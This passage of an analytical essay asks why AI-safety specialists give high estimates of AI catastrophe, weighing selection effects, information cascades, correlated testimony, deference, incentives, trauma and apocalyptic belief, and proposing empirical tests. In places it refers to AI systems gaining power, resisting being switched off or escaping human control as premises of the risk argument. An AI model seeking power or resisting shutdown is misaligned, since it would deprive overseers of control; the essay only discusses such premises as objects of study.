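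Nobody at the summit gave an estimate below 5 percent. If people had joined as they do in the example, about six of the 59 would have said 1 percent, so the real filter may be stronger, or people may raise their estimates after they join. One commenter complained of an "echo chamber" effect. The organisers had chosen guests partly for their outlook, recommended memos by prominent members that promoted work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, and then polled the guests on which risks deserved more resources. An organiser agreed that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but replied that attendees had themselves upvoted many of the memos and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them.

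The title of a talk can be enough to attract people who already agree with the speaker. At the Harvard event described earlier, 93 percent of the audience agreed before the speaker, Soares, began that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so his talk could not have persuaded them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares that 93 percent with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

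Selection also affects which estimates the public hears. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask* pointed out that people who appear on AI safety podcasts or use the term "P(doom)" (one's probability of an AI catastrophe) tend to have high estimates. People who think the question is silly are unlikely to have an estimate at all.

The same process removes worried people from the sceptics' side. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a forum discussion of the 2022 forecasting tournament, one participant said that people are more likely to become safety experts if they overestimate the risk. Another found this plausible, but replied that forecasters who put the risk above 1 percent might already have left forecasting for AI safety. In the example, the mean estimate among the 933 researchers who stay out of the field falls from 6.7 to 5.2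 percent. The reply is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but selection distorts the mean far more in a small field that people choose because of the danger than in the large population they leave.

### Does knowledge cause the concern?

Defenders of the specialists can say that they are selected for expertise too. Epidemiologists worry about pandemics more than most people do, and we usually attribute this to what they know rather than to a biased sample.

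Some evidence fits this reply. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field, found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all the experts, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence. This is one of the main premises of the argument for concern, and a researcher who has never encountered it is not in a good position to reject that argument.

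But selection would explain the finding equally well. Perhaps researchers who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety. Similarly, theologians know more arguments for the existence of God than most people and are more likely to believe in God, but an atheist would not accept that learning the arguments caused the belief. Field's survey can't separate the two explanations, and only about a tenth of his respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship in Cambridge. The safety researchers were also somewhat less familiar than their colleagues with the harder ideas in ordinary machine learning, so either group could argue that the other lacked relevant knowledge.

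The Harvard study comes closer to measuring the arguments' effect, because people gave estimates before and after hearing them. Of the 15 attendees who knew a little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The arguments, or the way Soares presented them, evidently changed newcomers' estimates in about an hour. We don't know how long the change lasted, or how far an equally able sceptic would have moved the same people's estimates in the other direction. Soares is also one of the study's two authors.

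### How careful people can copy a mistake

Once people have joined a field, they can see what others in it have concluded. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices one after another instead of using their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that this can happen even if everybody is rational.

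Suppose researchers announce one after another whether they think advanced AI is dangerous or safe, and both answers are equally likely at the start. Each researcher has private evidence that points to the right answer 70 percent of the time, and can see the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. If those verdicts and her own evidence together leave the two answers equally likely, she goes with her own evidence.

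1. Ann goes first and announces whatever her evidence suggests.
2. Bob can work out Ann's evidence from her verdict. If his agrees, he repeats her verdict. If it disagrees, the two cancel and he follows his own. Either way, his verdict reveals what he found.
3. Carol sees that Ann and Bob both said "dangerous". Even if her own evidence says "safe", it is one piece against two, so she says "dangerous" as well.
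4. Dan knows that Carol would have said "dangerous" whatever she had found. He learns nothing from her, so he is in the position she was in and says the same, and so does everyone after him.

Ann and Bob are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, their evidence cancels and Carol starts afresh. The run therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16 percent. This is the same for ten people as for ten thousand, because only two people's evidence ever counts. If everyone had published their evidence, a reader who added it all up would almost never be wrong.

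The error rate depends on the details of the model. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later work, assumes that people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, and its formula then gives an error rate of about 25 percent. A slightly better-informed leader can raise the error rate. If everyone knows that Ann is right 71 percent of the time and the others 70 percent, Bob should copy her whatever he has found. So should everybody else, and the whole group is then wrong 29 percent of the time. The review mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following their senior colleagues.

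The model fits yes-or-no choices about AI, such as whether to sign an open letter, better than it fits estimates of risk. People estimating risk can give any number, so their own evidence usually affects their answer at least a little. Someone who has heard ten colleagues say 20 percent but has found reassuring evidence may say 17, and others can learn from that. The model also assumes that people see only each other's conclusions, whereas safety researchers publish their reasons at length.

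Cascades are also fragile, because everyone knows how little evidence lies behind them. One new public fact, no more reliable than Ann's private evidence, can be enough to make the next person rely on her own evidence. In laboratory tests with 40 people in each sequence, a cascade formed and lasted in only 8 of 116 sequences. Peres, Rácz and colleagues proved in *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) that a group can avoid wrong cascades if people occasionally ignore everyone else and act on their own evidence. Pessimism about AI has survived two decades of surprising developments, which should have broken a simple cascade unless members learned to read every surprise as confirmation.

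### What ten endorsements are worth

Even if nobody copies anyone, people who trained together and read the same essays are liable to make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. For *k* equally good sources whose errors all have the same correlation *r* with one another, that number is

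*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A correlation of 0 means people's errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they always err together. Ten people with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 independent people. A hundred would count as just under two. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) explains that the number cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the correlation, no matter how many sources are added. The formula closely matched the results of a test of nine AI systems acting as judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), where the average correlation was 0.39 and the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges.

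This matters a great deal to a reader who relies on testimony. In the earlier example, one endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 3 raised a 5 percent estimate to 13.6 percent. Ten independent endorsements would raise it from 5 percent to 99.97 percent, but ten that together count as much as 1.8 independent ones would raise it to only about 28 percent. When hundreds of scientists sign a statement about extinction, the reader should still take notice, but the first few names should account for most of the change in the reader's estimate.

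Nobody has measured the correlation between AI safety specialists' errors, and 0.5 is only an illustration. It can't be inferred from how much they agree, since people may agree because they are right. Ten competent mathematicians who check a valid proof will all accept it because it is valid. Measuring the correlation would require asking the specialists many questions whose answers later become known, then checking whether they tend to be wrong together. The correlation might also differ between questions. Two specialists could make unrelated errors about next year's AI systems but the same errors about whether a superintelligent system would seek power.

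### Whom people defer to

Ben Garfinkel says in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that it is reasonable to defer to people one considers experts, especially for someone who doesn't yet know much about AI. Deference becomes a problem when people repeat a borrowed opinion as if it were their own, because listeners then count one person's judgment several times.

Sam Clarke worried about this in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 post about estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. He suggested that people say how they got their number, for instance by saying they took it from Ajeya Cotra because she seemed to have thought about it most. In a follow-up survey in October 2022, Clarke asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong to name the people they deferred to most on timelines, and 91 replied.

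The most common answers were Cotra and the respondents themselves, each named at least twice as often as anybody else. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo (later the lead author of *AI 2027*), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky (co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy). Clarke and his colleague grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. A newcomer who heard the same date from followers of all three would therefore have weaker evidence for it than three independent estimates would provide.

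The survey is useful evidence that people defer, but it doesn't show how much. Anyone on the two forums could answer, so the respondents were not a sample of AI safety workers. Clarke asked people whom they deferred to but not how much, and he asked about timing rather than danger. Some people may also have exaggerated their independence. One commenter thought it was "cool" in the community to have a view of one's own. Another suspected that he had claimed an independent view on the form. He said this view came largely from hearing what Cotra and Kokotajlo thought, and that the people around him were deferring to the same few figures.

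*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) reviews studies of networks whose members exchange estimates. These studies found that information can return to the person who first supplied it as part of someone else's estimate. If she takes it for independent support, she becomes overconfident. Suppose Cotra said 2040, twenty colleagues adopted her date without saying so, and she then noticed how many thoughtful people agreed with her. She might become surer of 2040 even though no one had learned anything new about AI.

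### Labels and the cost of disagreement

People may also report estimates they don't fully believe, or avoid thoughts that would embarrass them in front of friends. Most of the evidence for this in AI safety is testimony from people who have been in the community. Such testimony can show that some members feel pressure, but not how many do, and those who feel it most may be the least likely to say so in public.

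*Varieties of Doom* recalls that its author used to tell people privately that his P(doom) was 12 percent, while warning them that "doom" ran together several different ideas. At some point, it says, anyone above 10 percent became a "doomer", on the theory that such a high figure settles what one should do about AI, a theory he disagreed with. Such a label turns a graded estimate into a yes-or-no choice. Someone who moves from 12 percent to 9 has barely changed her mind, but she may seem to have changed sides. People who notice only her side lose the information in her number, and other people's views are easiest to copy when they are reduced to sides in this way.

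Field's paper describes the online debate as increasingly tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" (someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible) used as insults, but doesn't measure this. It does find that opinions cluster. People who expect AI systems to remain tools without goals of their own also tend to think that we can always switch them off and that the risks are overstated. This needn't be tribal, because the opinions support one another, as a system without goals has no reason to resist being switched off.

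Shared opinions that have little logical connection to each other would be better evidence of a group identity. In Field's survey, safety researchers agreed more strongly than academics that some AI systems may have a welfare that people should care about (4.3 to 3.3 on a five-point scale). A machine can be dangerous without being able to suffer, so the argument for concern about AI's dangers doesn't explain the difference. The safety researchers may have picked up both views from the same friends, or they may have spent longer imagining very advanced machines. The survey also included too few of them for the difference to be strong evidence.

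A discussion on LessWrong shows how mixed such testimony can be. A newcomer wrote that the community's despair had frightened him, and that it seemed wise to worry when people smarter than him were scared. He then listed the assumptions behind the pessimism and said that most were far from proven. Yudkowsky began his reply by telling him that this showed how much he was missing, which could easily discourage other doubters. But another member called the reply rude, several people agreed, and someone else answered the list point by point. The newcomer accepted about half the points but said he still didn't understand the hopelessness.

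Members also criticise the community as a whole. The post *How seriously should we take the hypothesis that LW is just wrong* discusses a complaint that alignment researchers have long disagreed about basic matters and have made few predictions that would distinguish their theories from ordinary expectations. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 respondents about the future of AI and what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Such questions suggest that the community doesn't punish all dissent, but it could still tolerate criticism of its methods while treating a very low estimate of the danger as a sign of misunderstanding.

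The wide spread of estimates is the best evidence against strong conformity. At the 2026 summit they ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50. Attendees even leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI systems seizing power by themselves. Conformity could still explain why nobody went below 5 percent. Attendees agreed more about timing, and the middle half put the year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving between 2031 and 2036. Clarke found people deferring to a few names on timing, but attendees may have agreed because they had seen the same evidence of progress.

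### How to tell the explanations apart

Selection, deference and social pressure predict different results if researchers do more than survey members once.

| Test | Selection | Deference | Social pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask people before and after they join | Estimates are high before and change little | Estimates move towards those of respected figures | Public estimates move towards the group's, private ones less |
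| Compare anonymous answers with signed ones | No difference | Little difference | Signed answers are closer to the group's |
| Watch what happens when a respected figure changes her estimate without giving reasons | Little change | Followers change too | Followers change mainly in public |

None of these tests alone would show that members are wrong. A person who defers to a reliable expert gets closer to the truth, and someone whose estimate rises after joining may have read more. To separate the effect of reading from the influence of colleagues, researchers could study the fellowships through which many people enter AI safety. These programmes accept some applicants and narrowly reject others who are about as worried and able. Researchers could give both groups the same reading list, including the best sceptical work, and ask for anonymous estimates a year later. If both groups had moved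 from 15 percent to 25, the reading would be the more likely cause. If only the accepted applicants had moved, and each had moved towards the average of their own office, that would be good evidence that their colleagues had influenced them.

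## Incentives, distress and belief in the end of the world

Some critics suspect that many pessimists want estimates of AI risk to be high, because they profit from alarm or because it meets an emotional need. Such motives may lead to motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one has a reason to want. A group can also end up with an inflated estimate even if none of its members wants a high one.

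### Who profits from alarm

Ng's letter in The Batch lists several ways to profit from fear of AI:

- A company that trains large models can push for regulation that burdens its competitors, including those that give their models away.
- An entrepreneur can attract investors by calling his technology dangerous, since anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot.
- Anyone can get attention cheaply by saying something alarming.
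- A company can play the rescuer by promising that its AI, unlike its rivals', will be safe. A politician can do the same by promising a law.
- A business that helps AI developers comply with regulations gets more customers when there are more regulations.

These incentives explain why someone might say that AI is dangerous, whether or not he believes it. Ng adds that he has seen people begin with mild statements, receive praise or attention, and become more alarmist over time. He thinks that after escalating a few times, some people keep going because they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said, which psychologists call commitment and consistency bias. Someone who repeats a warning for years may well come to believe it.

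Ng prefers to argue about the merits of a policy, such as whether it would stifle open-source AI, because motives are hard to guess. He also discloses that he strongly supports open source.

In *Dear AI Companies* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport makes a harsher complaint, accusing the leading companies of "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, but that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same that June, when it published a report on AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. Newport argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

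A company could accept the first half of this argument and still keep developing AI. Ford could remove the danger by no longer building the trucks, but an AI company that shut down would leave its rivals' systems as dangerous as before. The company might sincerely believe that the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders. Acting on this belief also lets it keep its revenue, so outsiders have good reason to be suspicious. Even if the company is insincere, Newport has shown only that its warnings are worthless as evidence, not that they are false.

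One of Newport's readers replied that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s also knew their product was dangerous, and went to great lengths to hide it. Another answered that AI companies publicize the danger instead, presumably also to attract investment. If the profit motive can explain both silence and alarm, it doesn't predict either. A critic who relies on it has to say in advance which companies should gain from frightening people. For example, a start-up looking for investors might, while a company selling software to hospitals probably would not.

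### People who gain nothing

If people are pessimistic about AI because they profit from it, for example by attracting investors, pessimism should be rare among people who can't profit. The public is the largest such group. In the 2025 YouGov poll in which 53 percent of American adults thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, 63 percent thought it at least somewhat likely to escape human control, according to SmarterArticles. But respondents may have picked up the fear from people who do profit, so their answers don't refute Ng.

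Surveys of researchers are a better test. A professor who tells AI Impacts that there is a 10 percent chance of human extinction or disempowerment gets no funding or headlines for it. The 2022 forecasting tournament offered AI experts and superforecasters the same prizes, yet the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was about eight times higher. The prizes can't explain this difference, though the experts' careers outside the tournament might.

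Some employees have given up jobs at AI companies because of their pessimism, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026. But a resignation can bring a great deal of attention, which is one of the rewards on Ng's list, so a critic has to weigh what a person gained against what he gave up. A critic also has to check whether the incentive came before the belief. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence long before any company could raise billions by building powerful AI, so that money can't have caused his original belief.

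Ng's idea of escalation instead predicts that people who have warned loudly in public will find it hard to retreat. Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, retreated a little. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion of a post called *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he said that his expected date for advanced AI had become about a year later over the previous year, and that he found this psychologically pleasant. Another participant had expected superintelligence between 2035 and 2045, gave up that forecast by about 2018 because progress was slow, and returned to it after seeing OpenAI's later language models. These are only two people, and both revised dates rather than the chance of disaster, but their revisions show that public commitment doesn't always push estimates in one direction.

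The same discussion suggests a subtler effect of incentives. *AI 2027* is named after the year its authors considered most likely, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Readers who saw only the title could easily think the authors were more confident of an early date than they were. One participant remarked that surprising predictions get more attention. This attention can make the public debate more alarming than specialists' own views, even if they all report honest estimates.

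Incentives probably affect what company leaders choose to say and which forecasts become famous, but they are a weak explanation of researchers' survey answers. Following safety researchers who leave for unrelated jobs could show how much incentives affect sincere belief. If their estimates of the danger fell soon after their salaries stopped depending on it, and no reassuring news had arrived in the meantime, Ng would have a strong case.

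### The trauma hypothesis

The author of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, who writes as Valentine, proposed an emotional payoff instead of a financial one. His father used to say that people who can't face their own death project the fear onto the world, so that ordinary problems look like the end of everything. Valentine suspects something earlier than the fear of death. He describes a possible mechanism in roughly four steps:

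1. An infant suffers before it has any concept of a mother, an object or a past. It wants someone to hold it, and all it can do is cry.
2. The pain doesn't fade, but comes to colour how the adult perceives reality.
3. The adult finds a real problem, such as AI, and describes it in terms that convey the old horror.
4. Others with similar pain agree that it is terrifying. This feels a little like being heard, but nobody has been comforted, so everyone has to cry louder.

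He compares the result to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but repeats. He thinks the fear of AI may likewise seem to keep growing even when the situation has hardly changed. People with this fear wouldn't notice, because they would be examining their pain through a worldview the pain had shaped.

The charge of Bulverism against this post is only partly fair, since Valentine doesn't deny the danger. When a critic pressed him, he put the chance at close to zero that AI risk is only psychological projection. He claims that distress makes people exaggerate a real problem and choose bad ways of dealing with it, such as spending two decades frightening others into action.

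Valentine's evidence is slight. He remembers parties in the 2010s where conversation kept drifting to infinite torture and similar horrors. He also remembers explaining humanity's neglected problems to a stranger at a retreat. The stranger said he seemed upset and offered him a hug, and Valentine began to cry. His account may be true of his own feelings, but it is very weak evidence about anyone else's. One participant in the discussion, who sometimes worked 70 hours a week, said his mood was not especially dour and he would work about as hard if he expected AI to take 15 years longer.

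In another objection, a critic found it implausible that childhood trauma had distorted many accomplished researchers' judgment about AI but not their work on questions where others could check the answers. Valentine could reply that few other questions are frightening enough to set off the mechanism. That may be right, but it would leave few other subjects on which to test the explanation.

Valentine acknowledges that if he is wrong, it might be hard to show that conclusively, and that someone who is sure of her view of AI could reasonably ignore his suggestion as a "hard-to-falsify distraction". He therefore proposes that if the world in January 2028 feels basically as it did in mid-2025, but people still say that disaster is just around the corner, the community should pause and consider whether emotional work is more urgent than AI strategy.

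### What January 2028 could show

Several people replied that he had picked the wrong year. One said that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that most people did not expect anything terrible by 2028. Another put the middle of his range at 2030 to 2032, and said that if 2028 was uneventful, he would think that only a few years remained. Valentine had not known this, as almost everything he heard came from people worried about the next few years.

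We would learn little about such people from a quiet January. Suppose a specialist gives a 20 percent chance that AI will have visibly transformed or wrecked the world by then. If she is right about the odds, the chance of a quiet January is 80 percent. If she expects everything far too early and the real chance of upheaval is almost nil, a quiet January is almost certain. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should, after a quiet January, put the chance that she expects everything too early at about 56 percent. If she had said 90 percent instead of 20, that figure would be about 91 percent.

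Even if the bolder specialist's prediction failed, we couldn't tell whether the cause was trauma or an honest miscalculation, and the failure wouldn't show that AI is safe. Another participant said that a quiet 2028 would be evidence that powerful AI is further off, but not much evidence about how dangerous it will be when it arrives. He would be more reassured if AI needed ever more computing power, or if progress in methods slowed despite the wide use of capable coding systems.

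The two sides may also disagree about whether the condition holds. Valentine said he couldn't precisely define "basically like it does today". In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI was already producing much of the company's code, and that some of the best engineers he knew were handing over almost all their programming to AI. People who find that alarming will say in 2028 that the world has changed. Valentine's supporters can answer that the danger only seems to be getting closer, just as a Shepard tone seems to keep rising without getting higher.

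Valentine asked what we should observe if distress, rather than sound judgment, explains the focus on doom. He suggested that forecasts of doom would keep proving too early, but called this test slow and noisy. A clinical trial would be faster. Researchers could recruit AI specialists who are both worried and distressed, give half of them an effective treatment for anxiety straight away, and put the rest on a waiting list. Both groups would estimate the risk before and after the treatment. If the treated group's estimates fell from 30 percent to 15 while the others' stayed at 30, distress was probably raising them. If the treated specialists became less anxious but still said 30 percent, that would count against the hypothesis, at least for the kind of distress that the treatment relieves.

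### Anxiety, depression and general gloom

Some writers go further than Valentine and suggest mental illness. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, another LessWrong post, connects belief in an AI catastrophe with paranoid personality disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, generalised anxiety, schizophrenia and bipolar mania. The post contains no data, and its list of disorders is so broad that almost anyone who worries about AI could be matched to one of them.

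*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,270 adults from the general population in Germany. Participants rated their agreement with 21 statements about being afraid of AI (total score 21 to 147) and answered standard questionnaires about depression and anxiety. People with more symptoms of anxiety tended to be more afraid of AI (a correlation of 0.34), as did people with more symptoms of depression (0.32).

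This is evidence that anxious people are more afraid of AI, but the relationship is moderate. General anxiety accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the scores. Someone one standard deviation more anxious than average, or more anxious than roughly five people in six, would typically score 11 points higher. The correlation also doesn't show which causes which, since a translator who expects AI to take her job may become anxious as a result.

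More importantly, the scale doesn't measure estimates of catastrophe. Eight of the 21 statements are about learning to use AI, including one about being afraid to read the instructions. Others are about losing jobs, becoming lazy or finding humanlike robots creepy. Two mention AI getting out of control or robots becoming independent, but respondents aren't asked for a probability. The people with the highest scores don't resemble AI specialists either. People with little education averaged 76.9, while highly educated people averaged 65.5.

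Suppose specialists' estimates were as strongly correlated with their anxiety as these scores are, and varied as widely as the estimates at the 2026 summit of AI safety leaders. A specialist one standard deviation more anxious than her colleagues would then estimate about 15 percent where they estimate 10 percent. That effect would be worth correcting, but it couldn't explain the gap between an estimate of 30 percent and one of 0.4 percent.

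A second study, *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, reports that 96 percent of about 300 participants feared death, and relates this to rapid advances in AI. The finding is less dramatic than it sounds, because one of the statements behind such figures, "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", doesn't mention AI. A person could agree with it because of her age or an illness.

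Studies that compare depression or anxiety scores with numerical estimates of AI risk are hard to find, whether for specialists or the public. Without them, the claim that pessimists are depressed is a guess. Knowledge is a rival explanation that has at least some supporting data. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 41 percent of the experts less familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 15 percent of those who knew the term. It isn't obvious why distress would produce this difference, though worried people may read more about AI safety.

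A milder version of the theory is that people give high estimates because they are gloomy in general. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who worried about AI tended to worry about other disasters too, which gives this version some support. But many worried specialists are hopeful about technology in general. Valentine recalls that the community he joined in 2011 was excited about faster science and a spacefaring human race. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to bring enormous advances in biology and neuroscience if people can manage the risks.

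Nobody knows how typical these examples are. Researchers could find out with a questionnaire that asks AI specialists about nuclear power, gene editing, new vaccines and space travel as well as AI. If those with the highest estimates of AI risk were also unusually afraid of vaccines, general pessimism would be a good explanation. If they were keener than average on everything else, the critic would have to explain their worry by something particular to AI.

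### How a technological apocalypse spreads

Other critics look for the cause in the culture instead of the individual. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that since the First World War, Western societies have had a steady appetite for stories of technology destroying civilization. He finds nothing comparable before then. In the nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that industry would run out of coal, but the public took almost no interest. After 1918, nearly every pundit feared that new weapons would end civilization. Later generations feared nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

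He thinks that each apocalyptic prediction that catches on goes through similar stages. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then paint a vivid picture of how it could happen within a decade or two, with looser arguments but careful caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the picture without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, usually because they are tired of waiting rather than because anyone has refuted the argument.

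On this account, people go wrong when they move from thinking superhuman machines are possible in principle to thinking they will arrive soon. The idea that such machines would be dangerous is old, and inspired a 1920 play about a robot uprising. Landau-Taylor says the specialists have added little to it, but have lent authority to the claim that the machines are close. He thinks their quantitative models conceal a shared feeling that the time is near.

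This is a plausible history of how the public came to hear about AI risk, and the stage in which caveats get lost fits what happened to *AI 2027*. It is less convincing as an explanation of why specialists would be wrong. Others have been able to check some of their claims about the speed of AI progress, and in the forecasting tournament the AI experts expected too little progress. Forecasts of superintelligence could still be far too early, but other people's failed alarms don't show that they are.

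Some fears in this history faded largely because governments and engineers dealt with the problem. Landau-Taylor notes that wealthy countries made industry install filters and treat its waste in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Someone who looked only at the rise and fall of public concern couldn't tell these cases from false alarms. Landau-Taylor himself says that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits, and that the popularity of such stories is a reason to insist on a complete argument.

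### Belief in the end of the world

Psychologists have begun to study apocalyptic belief directly. In *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), Matthew Billet and three colleagues report six pilot studies and a main survey of 1,409 American adults. Nearly a third of those surveyed believed the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers wrote a questionnaire that measures five aspects of such beliefs separately: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

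The researchers then asked each participant about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random. The technological category included unregulated AI, and the others covered natural disasters, pandemics, nuclear war and economic collapse (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). People who thought that the end was near, or that humans would cause it, considered their assigned risk more severe. Those who expected the end soon were also more willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law, while those who expected God to end the world were less willing.

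This is some of the critic's best evidence about the public. If people's views of the end of the world predict how seriously they take pandemics, economic collapse and AI alike, part of their worry about AI may have little to do with AI. But Billet and colleagues observed people at only one time, so beliefs about AI could instead be shaping those views. Someone who has concluded that AI is likely to kill everyone will therefore say that the end is near and that humans will cause it. The team also points out that such beliefs have consequences whether or not they are accurate.

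The study is less useful for understanding the specialists, who were not its subject. Nonreligious participants thought the end was less imminent than religious participants did, so a secular outlook doesn't by itself make people think the end is near. People who expected the end still took global risks more seriously when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious and upset, so an anxious personality doesn't explain the link in this sample.

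Apocalyptic belief may be comforting. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who think they have a role in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others. Valentine, by contrast, describes people whose fear grows because nothing comforts them. Both could be right about different people, but a critic who uses both explanations has to say which applies to whom, because otherwise they could account for either calm or panic.

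Some people who say that the end is near hardly seem to believe it. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites a poll from May 2012 in which one person in seven worldwide thought that the end was close, and 8 percent expected it that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Yet few of them took out large loans, which they would never have had to repay if the world had ended. The essay suggests that such predictions are partly entertainment, and it contrasts these people with climate scientists, whose behaviour fits what they say.

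The YouGov respondents could be similar. Among those who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful, which suggests that many people use the technology despite fearing it. Fearing AI and using it are consistent, because one person giving up chatbots makes no difference to human survival. Decisions with serious personal consequences, such as spending one's pension early, would be better signs of sincere belief. Valentine has heard people in his community say that saving for retirement is pointless and ask whether it is ethical to have children. If they act on this, they believe what they say, though they could still be wrong.

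### Comparisons with religion

Critics often say that fear of AI resembles a religion. Amodei, who warns about AI himself, makes a version of this charge in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (dated January 26, 2026, in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He tells readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. He writes that during 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

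Amodei thinks that the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023, and that the odds are good if people act carefully. He objects to certainty and tone, so his complaint would not count against a specialist who calmly gives catastrophe a 20 percent chance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was attacking anyone who spoke too plainly so that he could take a middle position that looked sensible. Amodei also runs a company that would suffer if governments took the extreme action he criticises, which is a reason to check how he describes the people who support that action.

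The resemblance to religion has some historical basis. *Covid-19 and the Apocalypse* summarises an argument that secular visions of the end of the world grew out of religious ones, and that both arise from disasters, social upheaval and disappointed hopes. AI comes closer to the religious pattern than most technological fears do, because the superintelligence Yudkowsky describes could bring either permanent utopia or ruin. Landau-Taylor points out that Christian movements expecting the Last Judgment also looked forward to a permanent utopia, whereas fallout and pollution could bring only ruin.

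But a true warning can have the same features as a prophecy. Suppose a small group of astronomers, who have special knowledge, finds a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2040. They announce that everyone will die, call for sacrifices, and promise that humanity can flourish if it acts in time. The difference is that other astronomers can check the asteroid's course, and the group will withdraw its warning if the asteroid turns out to be on another course.

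Critics who use the comparison with religion against AI specialists should therefore ask how those specialists respond to evidence. Some have named observations that would change their minds. The participant who abandoned his forecast around 2018 said he would again become much more doubtful about superintelligence if progress were still stalled in 2035. Valentine worries that such people will find new reasons to wait when the date comes, and nobody can rule this out in advance. It would help if they wrote down now which results in the next year or two would change their estimate and by how much, such as a control method working or failing on more capable systems.

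## Comparing the explanation with the arguments

If a bias has inflated somebody's estimate of AI risk, it must have affected some step in their reasoning. A critic who can name the step gives other people something to check. The test has four stages:

1. List the premises of the argument, and ask the person how likely each one is.
2. Work out which premise the alleged bias would distort.
3. Ask people who don't have the bias to judge that premise.
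4. See whether the person's estimates change when new evidence arrives.

Suppose a safety researcher assigns probabilities of 80, 70, 80 and 60 percent to the four premises of the argument for concern. Each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold, so she multiplies them and gets about 27 percent. A critic suspects that she attributes human drives to machines, which would mainly affect her estimate for the third premise, that many different goals reward gaining power. He could describe that premise in neutral words to economists and chess programmers who have never thought about AI risk. If they also say 80 percent, the bias probably had little effect on her estimate. Her overall figure should fall to about 13 percent if they say 40.

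The same arithmetic limits how much one bias can explain. To lower her total to 0.4 percent, roughly the superforecasters' estimate for extinction in the 2022 tournament, the new judges would have to put the third premise at about 1 percent. A bias would have to be extremely strong to raise an estimate for that premise from 1 percent to 80 percent.

| Alleged distortion | Premise it would affect | Possible judges |
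|---|---|---|
| Companies exaggerate what they sell | AI will far surpass people | Forecasters with no stake in AI companies |
| Words like "reward" suggest inner desires | Training may give systems unintended goals | Engineers who read a neutral description |
| People see human drives in machines | Many goals reward gaining power | Economists, chess programmers |
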